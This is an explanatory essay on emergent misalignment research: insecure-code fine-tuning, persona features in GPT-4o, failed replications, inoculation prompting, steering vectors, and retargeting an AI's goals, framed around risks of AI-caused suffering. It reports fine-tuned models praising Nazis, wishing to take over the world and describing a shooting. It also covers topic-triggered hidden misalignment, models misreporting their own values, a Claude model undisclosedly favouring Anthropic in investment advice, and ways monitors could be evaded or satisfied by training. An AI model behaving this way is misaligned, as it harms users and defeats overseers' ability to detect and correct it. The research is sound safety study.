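Developers who want to patch a rejected model can train it further, or they can look for the internal pattern behind an unwanted trait and weaken it directly. Much of the research on the second approach grew out of an accidental discovery in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues found that teaching a language model one narrow bad habit could make it hostile on unrelated subjects. They called the effect emergent misalignment and later published a version of the work in *Nature*. This matters for near misses because it suggests that a model trained to be kind also contains the makings of a cruel character, which researchers can find and strengthen or weaken.

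### The insecure-code experiment

Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models, training the finished models further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The users in these examples never asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaw. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that nothing else in the data marked the code as unsafe.

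The researchers then asked the models about things unrelated to programming. Some answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, and others expressed a wish to take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Most answers were still harmless. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that a misalignment rate of 20% came from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

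Two controls seemed to show that flawed code alone wasn't responsible. Models trained on secure code did not become hostile, and neither did models trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The second control suggests that the models were learning something about the assistant's character, because slipping security flaws into a stranger's program is untrustworthy but supplying them for teaching is helpful. However, *Conditional misalignment* later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data did give misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose, so the second control had missed part of the effect.

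Some of the hostile answers are cruel as well as dangerous. Schreiber and Goldstein had versions of the model DeepSeek-V3.1 complete a sentence about what they would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. The version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun and making them beg for their life before shooting them.

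### Persona features in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the characters that a language model learns from human text "personas". The full study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), looked inside GPT-4o for the personas responsible for emergent misalignment.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activity into 2.1 million features. They recorded how active each feature was on a set of test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 candidates whose activity had increased. They then added each candidate's direction to the activity of the original model to see whether it began to misbehave, and subtracted it from the misaligned models to see whether they improved. Ten features had the most control over misalignment, both in causing it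 and in reducing it.

One of these features, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also active on prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by giving it a character to play. When the researchers strengthened the feature, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil villain. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

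Fine-tuning could spread a narrow habit because it strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely. If those answers are bad advice, fine-tuning can strengthen a character who gives bad advice. That character also behaves badly elsewhere, so strengthening it changes answers on every subject. A model could in principle learn only the narrow habit, but *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) cites research by Soligo and colleagues which found that models do this only with an added penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Learning to behave badly in general was more stable and more efficient.

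OpenAI's researchers also produced emergent misalignment by training models on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Reinforcement learning produced it too, even though it gives the model only a score and no examples of bad behavior to copy.

Wang and colleagues easily reversed the misalignment in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. After 35 steps of training on secure code, with four examples per step, the model gave only one misaligned answer, and that one was ambiguous. Training on correct health advice for the same number of steps reduced misalignment to 0.5%, but the resulting model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining on an unrelated subject may therefore suppress the villainous persona without removing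 the original bad habit. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

### Follow-ups and failed replications

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs. The effect tended to appear after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs that produced it, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping training early, with at least 90% of the task learned. These results make emergent misalignment look more avoidable than it first did, though its link with size is a reason not to expect it to disappear in larger models.

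Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that a model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity, before fine-tuning, to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. The closer the prompt, the more evil the answer tended to be after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They found no such pattern when they instead instructed a model to act evil. Changing the data's format but not its content, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced the effect by about half.

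In the same month, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supported the persona account. In four open models, fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models, and weakening them brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The two sets of results are compatible if fine-tuning strengthens a villainous character mostly on prompts that resemble the training data. In that case the character is real, but "switching persona" describes the change poorly.

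A third dispute concerns the reversal. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. A quick recovery may therefore reflect a superficial difference between datasets. This doesn't overturn OpenAI's result, because they tested only one model and OpenAI used different data.

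A low overall rate of misalignment can conceal a large change in one behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scores eight kinds of behaviour separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. A regulator who saw only the overall rate might therefore miss a large change in cruelty.

### How close this comes to a near miss

Emergent misalignment resembles a near miss in two respects. First, a well-behaved model represents the opposite of its own character. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of the features that caused misalignment and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Developers could hardly keep such stories out of a model's training data, which makes hyperexistential separation harder to achieve.

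The other resemblance is that a small error can bring this character out. In an experiment listed on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, GPT-4.1 learned to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and the like. The data contained nothing harmful, but the model gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard test questions. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models that were better aligned to begin with deteriorated more when trained on insecure code. The correlation was −0.60 and remained after they controlled for model size. This resembles Tomasik's claim that a reversed goal does more harm the more accurate it was before it was reversed, but the cause may be different. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that fine-tuning may erode alignment the model already had, and they acknowledge that well-aligned models might be more sensitive to fine-tuning in general.

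The comparison fails on goals, because an AI that wanted to cause suffering would have to keep that goal across situations and plan around it. These experiments mostly score single answers to single questions, and the answers vary. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, asked each of their models 350 questions ten times. Every model answered many more questions harmfully at least once across the ten runs than it did in a single run. OpenAI's test also counts advice to commit crimes as misalignment, but a chatbot's recommendation to rob a bank is weak evidence that it has any goal, let alone the goal of hurting as many minds as possible.

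Weckauff and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment doesn't produce a single coherent character. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. The models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice nearly always said they resembled a misaligned AI. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice said in every run that they resembled an aligned one. Yet in ten attempts at each question, these three gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively. When shown one of its own very harmful answers beside an alternative, the insecure-code model picked its own as the one it would write only 14% of the time.

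An examiner therefore can't rely on asking a model about its values, even when the model has no plan to deceive anyone. In preliminary work, the same researchers found that the internal direction for harmful behaviour was almost at right angles to the direction for describing oneself as misaligned. Changing one would then barely affect the other.

Some of the fine-tuned models also pass standard tests but misbehave when a particular subject comes up. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a prompt about being bored mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A near-miss model could similarly behave decently towards people but have a serious fault that appears only when the subject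 is animals or digital minds.

A less dramatic result on the Center's list may be closer in form to a near miss. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 how likely the AI bubble was to burst, on behalf of a user considering investing in an AI company. It gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly didn't tell the user that the choice of company had influenced its answer. The harm is slight, but the model's values affected its answer while it appeared to be helping.

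### The Center on Long-Term Risk's work on malicious characters

The Center on Long-Term Risk is the s-risk organisation most involved in this research, and its staff contributed to the original insecure-code paper. Its earlier experiments concerned traits that could make AIs cause suffering as a result of conflict, and its present agenda also covers motives for causing suffering outside conflict. The agenda doesn't describe malicious characters as near misses, although a spiteful AI with a human idea of suffering would fit the definition.

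The Center helped develop a technique called inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction to each example asking for the unwanted trait, such as a request to write insecure code, and they leave it out after training. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answer, training puts less pressure on the model's general character to change. Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. The same mechanism probably explains why the educational control seemed to work.

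In *Conditional misalignment*, the inoculating instruction itself brought the bad character back. So did some innocent instructions of a similar form, and even one with the opposite meaning could do so. The Center's researchers have since tried adding the instruction to only some training examples and pairing the safest ones with a variety of ordinary prompts. They report that this reduced the leakage to the level of a model trained on clean data. The Center also warns that naive attempts to train a model to be aligned could just make its misalignment harder to detect.

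### Steering vectors and their side effects

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic developed a general method for measuring and changing a model's character, which they called persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. From the description, an automated procedure produces one set of prompts that brings the trait out and another that brings out its opposite. For cruelty, one instruction might tell the model to enjoy hurting people and the other to be kind. Researchers record the model's internal activity under both and subtract the averages:

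*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

The result, *v*, is a steering vector for the trait. To change the model's behaviour, researchers add a multiple of it while the model is writing:

new activity = old activity + *α* × *v*

A positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative *α* weakens it. Researchers can also measure how far the model's activity points along *v*, without changing the model, to see whether the trait is strengthening during a conversation or a training run. *Correct, Don't Delete* describes using the vectors to flag individual training examples that are likely to teach a bad trait, so that developers can remove or correct them before training.

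The same procedure works for traits that developers want. According to the textbook, other researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the five standard dimensions of human personality, and were able to combine them. A developer could use such vectors to build a character from separate traits, which is more ambitious than removing a fault.

Steering has side effects. A model steered too strongly becomes incoherent, so Wang and colleagues limited the strength of each feature to keep incoherent answers at or below 10%. Steering for honesty produced the false confessions in AuditBench. A vector can also do the opposite of what its users intend. When Li and colleagues took a direction for misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained instead on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. Removing the direction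 taken from the medical model itself reduced misalignment, as intended.

The failure is partly due to geometry. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the model that Li and colleagues edited, the average similarity between the medical and insecure-code directions was −0.04, so on average they were nearly at right angles. An edit can be inexact even when the similarity is high. If a developer pushes a model one unit along a direction whose similarity to the right one is *c*, the model moves *c* units the right way and √(1 − *c*²) units sideways. At a similarity of 0.8 it moves 0.6 units sideways, and at 0.95 it still moves 0.31.

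The sideways movement might be harmless, such as a change in tone, or it might alter the model's idea of who can suffer. Developers can't tell which from the similarity score. A stronger push increases the sideways movement along with the intended one, so a slight error in a vector matters more when developers use it to shape a model's whole character than when they use it to make a small correction.

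A developer could also get the sign of *α* wrong. One who keeps a vector for cruelty in order to subtract it could add it by mistake, and OpenAI's 2019 bug shows that such mistakes occur. In present models, the result would probably be malice so obvious that somebody would notice it at once. The danger would be greater in a system that adjusted its own steering after release, or in one capable enough to conceal the change.

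### Retargeting the search

A more ambitious idea is to give an AI a goal by editing its internals. John Wentworth proposed this in 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, and called it retargeting the search. He assumes that a trained AI will contain a general-purpose planning process that can work towards many different goals, much as a person can organise a party one week and find housing for visitors the next. He also assumes that the AI will have concepts that match the ones people care about, because both describe the same world. If both assumptions are true, researchers could find the planner and the concept of whatever they want the AI to pursue, then connect the two.

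Retargeting is appealing because it would completely solve inner alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goal its designers chose. Training can fail at this because it rewards behaviour, and an AI with some other goal may behave in the same way. Retargeting would set the goal directly. It would not make outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal, any easier. Wentworth says that aiming a superintelligence at "not-quite-the-right-target" would be disastrous. He is describing a near miss, though he doesn't discuss suffering.

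Before retargeting, the planner might pursue something unrelated to people, as a paperclip maximiser does. Afterwards it would pursue the nearest thing to human values that researchers could find inside it. Suppose an AI has one concept of what is good for people and another of what people say is good for them. The two would be active together on nearly all human writing, so researchers might easily choose the second. The AI would then plan competently to produce minds that approve of their own lives, which is close to the error in Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds.

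*The Pointer Resolution Problem* objects that an AI might have concepts of what people care about, but very fuzzy ones. Skill at finding concepts wouldn't help if the AI had never needed to settle whether, say, a simulated insect counts as a being that can suffer. Wentworth himself guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal terms than "human values". User intention would also be a safer target in one respect, because the AI wouldn't set out to fill space with happy minds unless a user asked it to.

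Commenters on Wentworth's post doubted that powerful AIs would contain a planner that anyone could redirect. One argued that an efficient search relies on shortcuts specific to its goal, so researchers would have to change those too. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide whatever the destination. Another commenter said that the chess program Stockfish is fast because it supplements its search through possible moves with rules of thumb and tables that are useful only for winning. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would have to develop new rules and tables.

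If the commenters are even partly right, retargeting could produce another kind of near miss. The AI would judge plans by human values, but consider only the plans that its old habits led it to generate. If a company had trained it by rewarding cheap production, it might compare twenty ways to run a factory farm and pick the kindest, without considering alternatives to factory farming.

A commenter also preferred methods that still work when interpretability is poor. In a debate between two AIs, even a crude tool might show that one of them was thinking about a weapon. Retargeting doesn't offer this kind of partial benefit, because researchers have to find the right concept before they can connect it to anything.

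### Detecting cruelty and installing almost correct values

St. Jules worried that methods for checking a model's values could also help people install them. The research on personas supports the technical part of this worry, because detection and editing use the same vector, but it doesn't show which use matters more for near misses.

The evidence for early detection is stronger. When Wang and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code in the training data, the toxic persona feature became noticeably more active once 5% of the examples were insecure. Their behavioural tests found no misalignment at 5% and only mild misalignment at 75%. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. *Conditional misalignment* gives a reason to take such early signals seriously. In that paper, models trained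 on data with only 5% insecure code misbehaved when asked to answer in the format of a Python program. The two experiments used different benign data, but the feature may have been detecting a fault that the standard questions missed.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence comes from easy conditions. They already knew what the fault was, a simple test could reproduce it, and they were comparing a model before and after brief training. The toxic persona also has a recognisable style, borrowed from villains in fiction. Even an excellent monitor for malice could miss an AI that calmly worked towards the opposite of human values, which wouldn't need that style, or an AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness, which might have the internal profile of a kind and patient carer.

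Experiments also show that developers can install traits, making a model more sarcastic, more honest or more villainous. It is conjecture that they could install a goal that governs a powerful AI's plans, or that they would choose an almost correct one. Wentworth's post is an argument about future systems, not an experiment. Gilg and colleagues failed to steer a larger model's preferences, which is a reason for caution about extrapolating from small successes.

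A regulator could have examiners measure traits with vectors that developers never see. This would help keep developers from training a model to satisfy the monitor, but it would not stop them from editing the model's traits, because they could easily make their own vectors. Anyone with access to a model's internal activity can extract one from a description of the trait.

Whether the tools reduce suffering overall depends partly on how much of the suffering from near misses is caused by cruel AIs. Suppose, for illustration, that cruel AIs make up a tenth of near misses but cause nine-tenths of the suffering, and that monitoring stops 80% of them. The number of near misses then falls by only 8%, but the suffering falls by 72%. If the same tools also encouraged developers to aim at human values more often, near misses of every kind would have to become about 3.6 times as common to cancel the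 gain. That couldn't happen if more than 28% of AIs would have been near misses without the tools, so the case for the tools is better if Byrnes is right that developers usually get close to human values by default. If cruel AIs caused only half of the suffering, a two-thirds increase in near misses would cancel the gain.
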